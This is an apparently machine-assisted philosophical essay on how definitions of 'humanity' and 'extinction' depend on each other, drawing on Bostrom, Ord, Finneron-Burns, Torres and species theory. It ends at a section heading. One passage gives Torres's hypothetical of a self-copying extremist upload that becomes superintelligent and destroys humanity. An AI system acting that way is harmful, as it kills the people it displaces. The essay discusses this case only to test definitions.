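# Judging whether humanity has ended: how the definitions of humanity and extinction depend on each other

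## Why the verdict needs two definitions

Human extinction is the end of humanity. In the plainest sense, it happens when the last member of our species, *Homo sapiens*, dies. Philosophers neglected the subject until recently, and most who now write about it ask whether human extinction would be bad or wrong, and how to prevent it. Anyone who asks these questions assumes that we could recognize the end of humanity. Usually we could, but in some cases two people could know everything that had happened and still disagree about whether humanity was extinct.

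Suppose every biological human has died, and billions of uploads carry on. An upload is a mind that has moved from a biological brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's processing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term along these lines in 2002, added that a successful upload keeps the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. All of the uploads in this scenario are successful. They remember their childhoods, write music, quarrel and do physics. Has humanity gone extinct?

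In *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on what that word means, Finneron-Burns argues that humanity ends if machines replace us, even machines that can do everything we can. She disagrees with Bostrom and with Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future. Both use "humanity" broadly enough to include such machines, so for them humanity would still exist. The three could agree on all the facts, including the date of the last death, the number of uploads running and even what it is like to be one, and still disagree about whether humanity had ended.

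(It matters that the uploads are conscious by stipulation. Without that, the parties might only be disagreeing about whether anyone is at home in the machines, which is a question of fact, though a very hard one.)

### Two ways to disagree about the same world

The disagreement can come from the word "humanity", even when both sides use "extinct" to mean that a kind has no members left and never will again. Someone who means *Homo sapiens* finds no members, while someone who follows Bostrom and means intelligent life that originated on Earth finds billions.

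Even if both people mean *Homo sapiens* by "humanity", they can still disagree because they mean different things by "extinct". In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) distinguishes several kinds of extinction, including terminal and final extinction. Terminal extinction occurs when our species dies out entirely and forever. Final extinction occurs when that happens and we also leave no successors. A successor is a being that takes our place after us, whether by descent, design or copying, and it may not belong to our species. Uploads are successors, so in the upload world our species has undergone terminal but not final extinction, and a person who reserves "extinct" for the final kind will not call it extinct.

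Torres illustrates the same split with genetic engineering. In this scenario, people alter their genes so much over one or two generations that a new species arises, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* later die out. The members of the new species are posthumans, successors whose capacities exceed ours so far that one may doubt whether they are still human. As in the earlier case, the old species is gone for good and something has taken its place.

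The second dispute can persist even when the first is settled, because a person can deny that uploads are human and still think "extinct" is the wrong word for a line that has successors. Similarly, nobody thinks that Italian is Latin, yet many people would hesitate to say that Latin died out in the way Etruscan did, which left no descendant languages.

| What "humanity" means | What "extinct" means | Verdict on the upload world |
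|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | No members left, forever | Extinct |
| *Homo sapiens* | No members left, forever, and no successors | Not extinct |
| Intelligent life that originated on Earth | No members left, forever | Not extinct |

The two "not extinct" verdicts have different grounds, so the definitions behind them can disagree in other cases. Suppose our descendants evolve over a few million years into a new species of small-brained foragers, and no other intelligent life from Earth remains. On the middle pair of definitions, humanity is not extinct, because our species has successors, but on the bottom pair it is. Two people who agree about the uploads may therefore disagree about the foragers.

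### The link between the two words

In a 2023 essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres remarked that "human" and "extinction" both have many different and "equally legitimate" definitions. Finneron-Burns quotes the remark in her paper with "humanity" in place of "human", though the change doesn't affect her argument. A footnote explains that Torres concentrates on the senses of "extinction" and she concentrates on the senses of "humanity". But she doubts that anyone can keep the two tasks wholly separate. She calls the concepts "inextricably linked" and asks how we could know that humanity has gone extinct without knowing both what humanity is and what extinction is.

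Her question supports a fairly modest claim, that a verdict needs both definitions. "Inextricably linked" suggests something stronger, that how we define one word limits how we can sensibly define the other. The footnote contains no argument for the stronger claim, but the case of the uploads gives a reason to believe it. If "humanity" already includes all our successors, it is redundant to add that humanity is extinct only when it has no successors, because any successor that could prevent the verdict is already a living member of humanity.

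Several definitions are legitimate, so a dictionary cannot decide between them, but Torres's remark does not imply that they are equally good for every purpose. Finneron-Burns lists the options and ends by defending a definition of her own.

The definition of extinction matters because people use the word to say what they want to prevent. If we only wanted to describe the world, we could say that *Homo sapiens* is gone and the uploads carry on, and the dispute would be merely verbal. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, published a 22-word statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton were among those who signed it. The statement does not define extinction, so a person who wants our species to survive and a person who hopes to see it replaced could both have signed in good faith.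 Torres argues that some notable signatories would not mind the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* if the right successors took over. Torres is a fierce critic of the circles in question and generalizes broadly about them, but grants that not every signatory belongs to them. One can reject the accusation and still accept that the statement's wording is ambiguous.

### Going extinct and being extinct

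"Extinction" is also ambiguous in a way unrelated to successors. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates going extinct, the process or event by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state that follows. Dying and being dead differ in the same way, and a person can dread the first without being troubled by the second. Torres needs the distinction for ethics, because some philosophers hold that extinction is bad only in how we die out, while others hold that the lasting absence of people is a further loss, perhaps a far greater one.

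The distinction matters for a verdict because the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct have different dates. If everybody freely decided to have no children, humanity would be going extinct for a century or so, but it would not be extinct until the last person died. A remnant too small to recover may also be certain to die out while thousands of its members are alive. Torres mentions estimates of the smallest viable human population that range from 150 people to 40,000, and below that size a population lacks the genetic diversity to persist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the loss of reproductive viability from completed extinction, which in the strict biological sense requires that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remain. "Humanity is finished" can therefore be true decades before "humanity is extinct" is, and a careless reader may mistake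 the first claim for the second.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had, so the term covers more than extinction. EA Forum's *Human extinction* reports that extinction is one of three main types in Ord's typology. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom as counting a future in which a small population "ekes out a miserable existence" as an existential catastrophe, although people still exist in that future.

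The difference affects how to read published estimates. Ord puts the chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in ten. This is a weaker claim than a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies, though the two are easy to confuse.

The collapse of civilization is also not the same as extinction. People live scattered over the globe and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to kill all the survivors. A species could also die out without a separate stage of collapse first.

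Extinction is one of several kinds of existential catastrophe only if "humanity" means the same thing in the definitions of both. Bostrom writes that if evolution or technology changed our species so much that it no longer met the biological criteria for being *Homo sapiens*, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" and might be very desirable. In a passage that Torres quotes, he suggests that permanently ruling out such a transformation might be an existential catastrophe. If "humanity" means the biological species, these judgements imply that humanity could go extinct without a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe could occur while the species lives on unchanged. Bostrom does not contradict himself, because he does not use "humanity" to mean the species, but a reader who does will find his position baffling.

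### Why nobody asks this about the dodo

When scientists declare a species extinct, usually in retrospect, they mean that its last individual has died, as happened with the dodo. Finneron-Burns notes that a purely biological definition of humanity would make our own case just as simple. Biologists cannot apply this test when one species changes gradually into another, because there is no last death to look for. Unlike dodos, humans could raise a similar problem by redesigning themselves or building successors to take over from them.

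*Homo sapiens* might die out and leave heirs. Gene editing could produce descendants of another species, uploading could produce copies, and AI could produce successors with no human ancestry. Some writers have hoped for this. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully expected our "artificial progeny" to displace us, and in 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued for engineering our own extinction to free resources for artificial creatures with better lives. None of this may ever happen, but if a definition leaves the verdict open whenever there are heirs, we can't use it to judge the very futures these people disagree about.

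We also value more about ourselves than the survival of a species. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines generations of humans who each start again from nothing, with no knowledge that earlier generations existed. He grants that the species survives, but says that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Each generation of dodos presumably started from nothing too, but no one thinks that any of what we mean by "dodo" was lost as a result. Finneron-Burns takes Frick's remark as a sign that he means something more by "humanity" than the collection of humans. She finds that other philosophers also include their reasons for valuing humanity in their definition of it, and she does not think they are necessarily wrong to do so. Under such a definition, whether humanity has ended depends partly on what one thinks is worth preserving, so zoology alone cannot settle it.

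There is some case for not accepting that drawback. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) focuses on human extinction rather than global catastrophes in general, partly because the survival of the human species is a relatively concrete outcome whose importance most people accept. That seems right for a plague or an asteroid that leaves nobody and nothing behind. With the uploads, "no living *Homo sapiens*" is just as concrete, but people no longer agree on whether it is what matters.

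The dodo also had outside observers, who could judge afterwards whether it was extinct. If our species dies out, no member of it will be left to make that judgment, and any uploads who made it would be deciding whether they themselves count as part of humanity. We therefore have to define "humanity" and "extinction" beforehand.

Judging whether humanity has ended requires first choosing a definition of humanity and then one of extinction, before checking that the two fit together and testing the pair on hard cases. A pair that works on those cases can go into a resolution criterion, the written rule for judging whether a forecasting question has come out yes or no. The pair also gives a fixed standard for checking arguments in which either word changes meaning.

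## Deciding what counts as humanity

The Cambridge English Dictionary defines humanity as all living human beings collectively, and Finneron-Burns expects that most people would say much the same. This definition depends on what counts as a human being. Finneron-Burns reports that the scientific definition includes every member of the genus *Homo*, so it covers *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* as well as us. Because every other species in the genus died out long ago, she uses "humans" to mean *Homo sapiens* alone.

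The species *Homo sapiens* and the genus *Homo* contain the same living people, but the genus included other species in the past and may do so again. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, mentions Neanderthals, Denisovans and australopithecines as organisms we might be unsure whether to count as human. Taxonomists usually place only the first two in *Homo*, so the genus definition would include them and exclude australopithecines, though nobody drew that boundary with the end of humanity in mind. If our descendants became a new species of *Homo*, humanity would have ended under the species definition but not the genus definition.

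Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines that natural selection works on us for millions of years and produces a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, that is wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic than we have ever been. Anyone who equates existential risk with the extinction of *Homo sapiens* has to count this outcome as a catastrophe, although it "looks positively desirable". Torres calls this objection the Problem of Good Extinction. It is a problem only for people who use the species to define a catastrophe. Someone who is just asking whether humanity still exists can answer that it doesn't without treating its end as bad.

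### Definitions that leave the species behind

In a 2013 paper that Finneron-Burns quotes, Bostrom avoids the problem by defining humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "the particular biologically defined species *Homo sapiens*". He does so because he thinks a change of species need not be a catastrophe. Our descendants might lose only the ability to interbreed with people like us, which is one test of belonging to the same species. He therefore sees no reason to suppose that the concept of a biological species "tracks what we have reason to value".

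This works well against the idea that whatever matters about us must belong to our species. It gives less support to Bostrom's alternative definition, because that definition doesn't track what we value particularly well either. Torres imagines a volcanic winter that lasts decades, kills every human and spares the chimpanzees. Chimpanzees do worse than humans on intelligence tests, but they are surely intelligent, so Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived. Bostrom could reply that he means a higher degree of intelligence (Finneron-Burns takes "Earth-originating intelligent life" to refer only to human beings, at least for now). He would then have to say how high, and Torres doubts that any fact settles that.

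In Torres's other case, the Problem of Bad Extinction, someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist. The upload copies itself many times, and the copies make themselves far more intelligent than us, destroy us, colonize the cosmos and live happily from then on. Torres acknowledges that Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe, but Bostrom's definition of humanity gives him no grounds for doing so, because Earth-originating intelligent life is doing better than ever.

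The definition also counts any intelligent life that originated on Earth as humanity, even if it didn't descend from us. If we died out next century and the descendants of crows built cities fifty million years later, they would qualify, but few people would say that humanity had returned.

Ord's definition of humanity excludes the crows. He explains in *The Precipice* that he talks about humanity because, as far as we know, nothing else responds to "moral reasons and moral argument". Without us, he thinks, nothing would push the world towards what is best or just. If we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants the word "humanity" to include them. The crows' descendants might well be moral agents, but we would not have given rise to them. The extremist's copies are harder to exclude, because they come from us, and if human fanatics are moral agents, it is hard to see why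 uploaded ones wouldn't be.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), also count successors as human if their moral status is comparable to ours. Mogensen explains that a being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally in their own right. A newborn baby has moral status but is not a moral agent, because it cannot weigh moral reasons. Successors who felt as deeply as we do but never deliberated about right and wrong could therefore be part of humanity on Greaves and MacAskill's definition but not on Ord's. Mogensen reports that philosophers disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees. If it doesn't, any successor with moral status would have a status comparable to ours and would qualify, however simple its mind.

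Finneron-Burns proposes defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", because this reflects what many people consider unique and valuable about us and gives results she finds plausible in her test cases. Her definition is narrower than the dictionary's, since a collection of living humans might lack reason or culture. It also excludes the machines that Bostrom and Ord would include.

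### Members, groups and ties to us

A definition of humanity can set a test for each member, set a condition for the group as a whole, or require some connection to us. Most proposed definitions do more than one of these.

| Definition | Test for each member | Condition on the group | Tie to us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Belongs to *Homo sapiens* | None | Depends on what a species is |
| Genus | Belongs to *Homo* | None | Depends on what a genus is |
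| Bostrom | Intelligent | None | Shared origin on Earth |
| Ord | Human, or a moral agent | None | New agents must arise from us |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Human, or of comparable moral status | None | Others must be our successors |
| Finneron-Burns | Has a human body | Reason, culture and flourishing | Same species as us |

Finneron-Burns's conditions make little sense unless they apply to humanity as a group, though she doesn't say outright that they do. Babies cannot reason and people in misery are not flourishing, but she surely doesn't mean to exclude them from humanity. She also writes that humanity, as she defines it, is separate from the individuals who make it up.

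Finneron-Burns thinks other philosophers already speak this way. Ord writes that the ability to cooperate allowed people to "form something greater than ourselves". She infers that, for him, humans who stopped cooperating would still exist, but not as humanity. That probably reads too much into the sentence, because cooperation could have made humanity what it is without being part of the definition. Her argument from Ord's phrases "our future" and "our potential" is stronger. She points out that her own future and potential are limited, since she is forty, has perhaps forty-three years left, and will not be singing at the Royal Opera House. Yet Ord's "our" includes her, so he must be speaking of something that lasts while its individual members change.

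A remark of Frick's raises the same issue. We can cherish or protect a valuable thing, he says, without wanting more instances of it. He needs this because he thinks we have reason to make humanity last longer but no matching reason to make it more numerous at any one time. Finneron-Burns asks what the instances are supposed to be. There can be more humans, but there can't be more humanities, since separate groups on different planets would still make up one. If Frick means humans, on the other hand, we could respect their value and simply create no more of them, and that leads to extinction. (Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this.)

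She compares humanity to a forest. People who want to keep the Great Sphinx of Giza need not carve another sphinx. To keep a forest, they have to plant new trees as old ones die, but they need not start another forest. The comparison seems to give Frick what he wants, because people can replant a forest indefinitely without making it larger. As she says, it also introduces a vague boundary, because nobody knows how many trees make a forest or how many humans make humanity.

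### What kind of thing a species is

Even *Homo sapiens*, seemingly the clearest candidate, needs further explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists offer over twenty prominent definitions of "species". Philosophers also disagree about the more basic question of what kind of thing a species is.

On the older view, a species is a class, and an organism belongs to it by having certain traits. Gold is a class in this sense because any atom with the right atomic number is gold, whether it comes from Earth or Andromeda. If *Homo sapiens* is also a class, anything with the defining traits is human, wherever it lives and whoever its parents were.

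In *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that species may instead be individuals. He did not mean organisms, a confusion he complains of. An individual in the logical sense is one particular thing, such as a river or a company, as opposed to a kind of thing. He drew four consequences:

- The name of a species is a proper name, like "France".
- A species has no instances.
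- A species has no defining properties.
- Organisms are parts of their species and not members of it, as a hand is part of a body.

Ghiselin compared the role of species in evolutionary theory to that of firms in economics. The comparison helps because a firm can replace all its staff and everything it sells and still be the same firm.

Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, argued for the same conclusion from the role biologists give species in evolution. A class has no location in space or time. Hull held that a species must have one to play that role, so it must be a historical entity. A class such as gold can't evolve, because gold's atomic number is fixed. If some gold atoms turn into something else, there is less gold, but gold itself has not changed. A species does change over time, as a lineage of ancestors and descendants.

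Evolving Thoughts' *what is an individual*, a blog post on the philosophy of biology, illustrates the difference with humanoids on a planet called Arcturus V who are biologically identical to us. They are human on the class view, but on the individual view they are not *Homo sapiens* because they have no place in our history. If we died out and they lived on, someone who holds the class view could say that humans still existed, while someone who holds the individual view would have to say that none did.

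The two views also differ on unusual cases. If humanity is a class defined by a list of traits, someone born without one of them is a doubtful case. A list that included reason, for example, would exclude some children. On the lineage view, a child of human parents belongs to the species whatever traits it has. An uploaded mind has no clear place in the lineage, because Ghiselin's definition of a species refers to reproductive competition among its parts, and scanning a brain is not reproduction in the biological sense. An upload could count as human on the class view if the defining traits were purely mental, though most biologists would want the list to include some anatomy.

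Brigandt reports in *Biological Species* that in the 1970s the view that species are individuals displaced the belief that they have essences, and that it remains dominant, at least among biologists. Its main rival now is the view that a species is a cluster of traits that some mechanism tends to keep together, so no single trait is essential. The cluster view can count a child who lacks reason as human, and it probably makes being human a matter of degree.

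If biologists are right that species are lineages, "*Homo sapiens*" should be classified differently among the definitions of humanity. It seems to test each individual separately, but it actually requires a purely historical connection to us. This also affects Bostrom's example, because a lineage can continue while its traits change. A population that redesigned itself until it could no longer interbreed with people like us might still be the same species. This doesn't affect his point about value. A lineage could continue through the small-brained foragers of the earlier example, and few people would think it had preserved what we have most reason to value.

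### Letting the reason for survival choose the definition

We can use biology to define *Homo sapiens*, but not to decide whether *Homo sapiens* is what we should be asking about. Mogensen considers a distant future much like the upload world, in which uploads have psychologies and virtual bodies like ours. He suggests that these people may be human "in some meaningful sense", and observes that many of us would value this outcome very differently from what we usually picture as extinction. If the survival of a biological group is not what concerns us, he argues, then what does concern us depends on our ethical commitments and on why they make us interested in survival.

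Some philosophers, including Frick and G. A. Cohen, think we have a special reason to conserve valuable things that already exist. Mogensen expects that someone who wants humanity to survive for this reason will define it by mental and physical similarity to people alive today, so descendants who become radically alien would not count. We treat other things we conserve the same way, since we wouldn't say a cathedral had survived if a finer one had replaced it.

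Other people care about the values that will govern the future. Mogensen writes that our present values are no doubt badly mistaken in various ways, but that starting from them may still offer the best chance of a good outcome. Otherwise the future will be shaped by nature, which has no values, or by a successor species with whatever values it happens to have. On this view it doesn't matter how little our descendants resemble us, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons". Whether they count as humanity then depends on whether each transition from us to them could be endorsed, especially where values change.

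These two definitions can conflict in either direction. Suppose that over a thousand years people argue their way to a new ethics, redesign their bodies accordingly, and become unrecognizable to us. Humanity has then ended by the standard of likeness but survives by the standard of endorsement. Now suppose that a regime drugs and indoctrinates everyone into holding whatever values suit it, but leaves their bodies and most of their habits alone. Humanity then survives by the standard of likeness but may well have ended by the standard of endorsement.

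The second standard needs more work than the first. Mogensen does not specify who has to endorse a change. People who live before it may reject it out of prejudice, and people who live after it will tend to approve, even if they have been indoctrinated. A long series of steps, each acceptable to the people who take it, could also lead to an outcome that the first generation would have found appalling. Presumably the test needs an account of what counts as a good reason for changing one's values, which is a large part of ethics.

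Mogensen's argument shows what each definition of humanity is for, and so what someone would have to argue to change another person's mind, but it does not show which definition is right. A conservationist who defines humanity by likeness will not give up that definition on learning a new fact about species, but she might if she decides that bodies were never what she wanted to conserve.

### Building what we value into the definition

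Mogensen uses our values to choose a definition of humanity. Finneron-Burns goes further and writes something we value, flourishing, into the definition. If someone who values humanity chooses likeness to living people as the test, someone who thinks humanity is a blight can still apply it and get the same result. If the test were flourishing, they would first have to agree about what makes a life go well.

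Finneron-Burns knowingly combines two things: what constitutes humanity and what gives it value. She introduces the distinction through Frick, who says we have reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, and not that it "grimly soldiers on". This can be read in two ways. If flourishing is part of what constitutes humanity, humanity ends when flourishing does. If flourishing only gives humanity its value, humanity continues without it, but we no longer have that reason to preserve it. Similarly, a blunt knife is still a knife, though a useless one, until someone melts it down. Finneron-Burns can't tell which reading Frick intends, but she argues that on either one he should accept that extinction would not be bad in a world where every life was wretched.

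Her own definition takes the first reading. The evidence for it is weak, because it rests on her suspicion that most people would not consider humanity to have survived in such a world. But someone who sees no point in carrying on amid universal misery is reacting to a loss of value. We would expect that reaction under either reading, so it can't show whether humanity has ended or merely become wretched.

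The definition also has awkward consequences for the past. Many populations have lived wretchedly, through famine, slavery or plague. If each member of humanity had to flourish, none of these people would have belonged to it, a repugnant result that Finneron-Burns gives no sign of accepting. The result doesn't follow if flourishing is a condition on the whole group, because other people were living better elsewhere. But then whether wretched people count as part of humanity depends on how strangers' lives are going. Suppose a disease kills everyone except the inhabitants of one miserable prison colony. The definition would imply that they stopped being part of humanity when everyone else died, even though their own lives had not changed.

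There may also have been a time, perhaps in prehistory, when everybody was wretched. If there was, the definition implies that humanity did not exist then, and that it either began later or stopped and started again. A definition is flawed if it allows humanity to have been extinct for a few centuries and then come back.

She could reply that flourishing, as she describes it, includes social relationships and connections, which people with very hard lives often have. On that view, humanity probably existed through most of history. To include even worse periods, she could require only the capacity to flourish, but people under a worldwide tyranny would also have that capacity, and she wants to say that humanity has ended in their case. Or she could say that humanity ends only when flourishing is lost for good. Past periods of misery would then not count as the end of humanity, since flourishing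 came back, but people living through them could not have known whether humanity still existed.

Pessimism raises another difficulty for Finneron-Burns's definition. David Benatar, whom Mogensen discusses, thinks human lives are not worth starting and that it would be better if there were no more people. If he is right, and if flourishing requires a life worth starting, then on this definition humanity has never existed, and Benatar cannot say that he wants it to end. A definition of humanity should allow pessimists to state their view, whether or not it is correct.

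Most of these objections don't apply to reason and culture. People who disagree about what makes a life good can still agree on whether a population has language, art and science. One could therefore keep those two conditions and treat flourishing as something that gives humanity value. On this view, humanity survives in the world of universal misery, though it would perhaps be better off not surviving. This description is less dramatic than hers, but it accounts for the same facts and allows that humanity could still be rescued.

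Torres's 2015 essay builds in value more directly, to deal with both good and bad extinction. It tentatively defines an existential risk as a risk to our current population or to "any future population that we care about". We would care about *Gedanken experimentus* but not about the fanatical uploads, so the definition handles both cases correctly. Referring to value is reasonable in a definition of existential risk, but it would make a poor definition of humanity. Groups who cared about different futures would count different populations as humanity, and whether humanity had survived could depend on which group one asked.

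### Why human bodies might matter

The other half of Finneron-Burns's definition, which requires human bodies, also needs a defence. Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who insists on them must explain why machines that could reason, make art and flourish wouldn't count as humanity, and that merely writing bodies into the definition doesn't explain this.

She takes her explanation from the philosopher Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", published in a 2006 collection. Williams distinguishes objective from subjective value. Whether humans, robots or some other species had these capacities would make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it may make a difference to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. On this basis, Finneron-Burns excludes both advanced artificial intelligence and intelligent aliens.

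Bostrom, by contrast, holds that species membership is no guide to what we have reason to value. The disagreement depends on whether something can be a good reason for us without being a reason for everyone. A mother has a reason to save her own child first that a stranger doesn't share. If Williams is right, our attachment to human beings gives us a reason of this kind, and an impartial observer's indifference is no objection to it. Mogensen assumes for his purposes that goodness reflects no particular individual's perspective, so his evaluation could not include such reasons.

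Much of the case against extinction doesn't depend on who is right here. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, holds that human extinction in the next century or two would plausibly be a massive catastrophe, both impartially and from a point of view with special concern for humans, even if other species survived. The case has to rest entirely on Williams's kind of partiality only when our successors have everything that an impartial observer would value in us.

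In those cases, kinship may not set the boundary where Finneron-Burns wants it, because it is a feeling that can extend beyond the species. A woman whose husband has uploaded his mind might feel much closer to him than to a stranger with a body. If that feeling is what counts, she has a reason to include him in humanity. Descent would give a firmer boundary, but bodies would then matter only as a sign of ancestry.

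Partiality also doesn't support her most striking conclusion, that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. People who care most about their own children would still hope that other people's children live if their own had to die. Someone could agree with Williams about favoring our own kind, and accept that humanity ends when the machines take over, but still much prefer the machines to an empty planet.

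The wish to conserve what already exists may be a better reason to include bodies in the definition of humanity, because it doesn't depend on humans being our own kind. If a valuable thing deserves to last even when something equally good could replace it, then human beings deserve to last, and so far all of them have had bodies. A conservationist still has to decide how much of a successor's likeness to today's humans must be physical, and whether a virtual body is enough.

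## Deciding what counts as extinction

The simplest test for extinction is to count the living members of humanity, however we define membership. The last-member rule that biologists apply to the dodo seems to mean that a species is extinct at time t when N(t), the number of members alive at t, is 0.

The formula also needs a condition about the past. N was zero for *Homo sapiens* throughout the Jurassic, but we weren't extinct then, because we hadn't yet existed. Odenbaugh's *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction* quotes the philosopher Alastair Gunn, who points out that calling a species extinct describes its past as well as its present. There used to be moa, and now there are none. So a species is extinct at t only if N was above zero at some earlier time.

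The count also depends on what we regard as alive. Odenbaugh cites a dictionary of ecology that calls a group of organisms extinct if none of its members is now living. He objects that a plant species would then go extinct whenever all its plants were dormant. In 2012 researchers reported growing fertile plants of the narrow-leafed campion from fruit tissue that had lain in the Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years. If that tissue had been all that remained of the species, the campion would have been extinct for millennia by the dictionary's definition, which seems wrong. The biologist Ben Novak suggests counting single cells that can still give rise to an organism as members of a torpid species. We would face a similar choice if the last adult human died while fertility clinics still held frozen embryos. The count would be zero or very large, depending on whether a frozen embryo is a living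 human being.

### Gone for now or gone for good

The "last" member of a species can mean the last so far or the last there will ever be. The formula N(t) = 0 captures only the first meaning. The second requires the count to stay at zero, so that N(u) = 0 for every time u from t onwards. This is terminal extinction, the sense most people have in mind according to *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025).

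The bucardo was a subspecies of wild goat that lived in the Pyrenees. The last one, Celia, died in 2000. *Bringing Them Back to Life* (Zimmer, 2013) describes how Spanish and French scientists cloned her. The clone was born on July 30, 2003, and died within minutes. If the clone was a bucardo, the number of living bucardos was zero for about three years, one for a few minutes, and then zero again. The bucardo therefore went extinct twice, as Zimmer tells it, unless extinction has to be permanent. In that case it went extinct only once, in 2003, and anyone who called it extinct in 2001 was wrong, even though no bucardo was alive at the time.

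In *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, Slater and Clatterbuck prefer a definition of extinction that doesn't require permanence. They call a species extinct when it has no living members, and leave open whether it could return. Such a species normally never comes back, but they warn against confusing what normally doesn't happen with what can't. They compare a species to a synthetic element that decays soon after a laboratory makes it. Someone might one day make more, but until then it would be misleading to say that the element exists.

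The last chapter presented an objection to definitions under which humanity stops existing during an age of misery and comes back afterwards. That result is strange because people were alive throughout. It is less strange to say that humanity was extinct for three centuries if nobody was alive during that time.

If extinction must be permanent, declaring a species extinct also means predicting that it will never return. Odenbaugh considers the worry that if any vanished species might be brought back, we could never declare one extinct. He replies that even in the best circumstances nobody can extract information from DNA after about 1.5 million years, so we can be confident about species that disappeared earlier than that. This reply works well for trilobites but is less helpful for humans, because we have already stored our genome sequence on computers, and that record can outlast the DNA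 itself if someone or something keeps copying it.

### Too few to recover

Requiring a population of zero may seem too strict. If only eleven people were left, all of them elderly, many would say that humanity had effectively ended. One could therefore call a species extinct when its population N(t) is below some threshold k. This threshold could be the size of the smallest viable population, since smaller ones lose fitness through inbreeding and random genetic change, according to Wikipedia's *Functional extinction*.

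The number k is only a stand-in for the capacity to recover. A hundred thousand people, all past childbearing age, would exceed most thresholds but still die out, while a much smaller group of healthy young adults might fall below the threshold and recover. If they did, the threshold rule would imply that humanity had gone extinct and returned, even though people had been alive throughout. A better test would assess the capacity directly. A species is functionally extinct when it still has living members but can no longer reproduce and recover.

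In Finkelman (2018), in *Extinction, resolved*, the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator from Tasmania, illustrates how much depends on the definition. Finkelman distinguishes three kinds of extinction:

- A species is functionally extinct if its members are practically incapable of continuing any lineage. The thylacine reached this point by 1935, when the wild populations had probably gone.
- A species is demographically extinct if every member is dead. The last captive thylacine died on September 7, 1936.
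- A species is substantially extinct if the information needed to produce new members has disappeared. Preserved thylacine fetuses still contain genetic material, so by this standard the thylacine isn't extinct at all.

*Of Endlings*, a post on *Extinct*, a blog about the philosophy of paleontology, gives an argument for dating a species' extinction to before its last member dies. It treats species as the units of evolution, as organisms are the units of life. Death is the end of living, so extinction should be the end of evolving. An endling, the last surviving individual of its kind, can't continue the process of evolving, so by this standard its species may be extinct while it is still alive.

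With people, it is odd to say that extinction has already happened while someone is still alive. The last woman on Earth could truly say that humanity would end with her. Her situation fits what Torres calls going extinct better than being extinct. What counts as "practically incapable" also depends on the available tools. A population of only women can't reproduce unaided, but it could recover if it had a working sperm bank. It might therefore become functionally extinct when the bank's freezer failed and stop being so when someone found another working bank, even if nobody was born or died in between.

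(Ecologists also call a species functionally extinct when too few members remain for it to play a significant role in its ecosystem. That sense is of little use here. Humans who moved into sealed habitats and left the rest of nature alone might do very well.)

Finkelman worries that "extinction", with three such different meanings, doesn't pick out a single property of species. He therefore defines it as a relation between a species and its observers, and counts a species as extinct if we can't reasonably hope to see it again. In *On the Death of Species*, he puts this in terms of probability, so that a species is extinct if the chance that any observer will encounter it approaches zero. Functional, demographic and substantial extinction are then stages in the decline of that chance.

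Biologists come to declare a species extinct when no one encounters it anymore, but that makes a poor definition of extinction. Before 1938, scientists knew the coelacanth, a fish, only from fossils and had no reason to hope for a living one, yet coelacanths had been swimming off the coast of South Africa all along. And if humans died out and left no other observers, no one would ever encounter a beetle again, but beetles would still exist.

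### When one species becomes another

A species can also disappear without dying out, by changing gradually into another species with no break in descent. Biologists call this phyletic extinction, or sometimes pseudoextinction, a name that reflects many biologists' view that it isn't extinction in the full sense. Some have suggested that *Hyracotherium*, an early relative of the horse, evolved into horses and zebras in this way, though it is hard to tell from fossils whether an animal was an ancestor or a cousin.

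One reason to deny that this is real extinction is that nothing has to happen to the animals. In every generation, parents raise young that anyone would assign to the same species as their parents, and the population may be thriving. The date of the supposed extinction depends on where taxonomists divide the lineage. If they moved the boundary by a hundred thousand years, the date would move too, but no animal's life would have been different.

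Under the last-member rule alone, a species that evolves into another counts as extinct. Once taxonomists have drawn the boundary between the two, the number of members of the old species falls to zero and stays there. Biologists who deny that this is extinction therefore add the condition that the species must leave no descendants of a different species. Torres's final extinction adds a similar but wider condition for humanity, that we leave no successors of any kind, including machines. If S(t) is the number of successors at time t, extinction in this sense requires both N and S to be zero.

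Phyletic extinction is also different from replacement by one's own descendants. In the genetic engineering scenario from the first chapter, a last human dies among the posthumans, and she may leave no children. If everyone's descendants changed together, there would be no last human whose death anyone could point to. A definition that requires the absence of successors treats both cases alike, but someone who cares about the people left behind has reason to distinguish them. (Torres's own comparison obscures a related difference. Terminal extinction would make us disappear "just like the dinosaurs and dodo before us", but dinosaurs left descendants, namely birds, and dodos left none.)

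### Whether a recreated species is the old one

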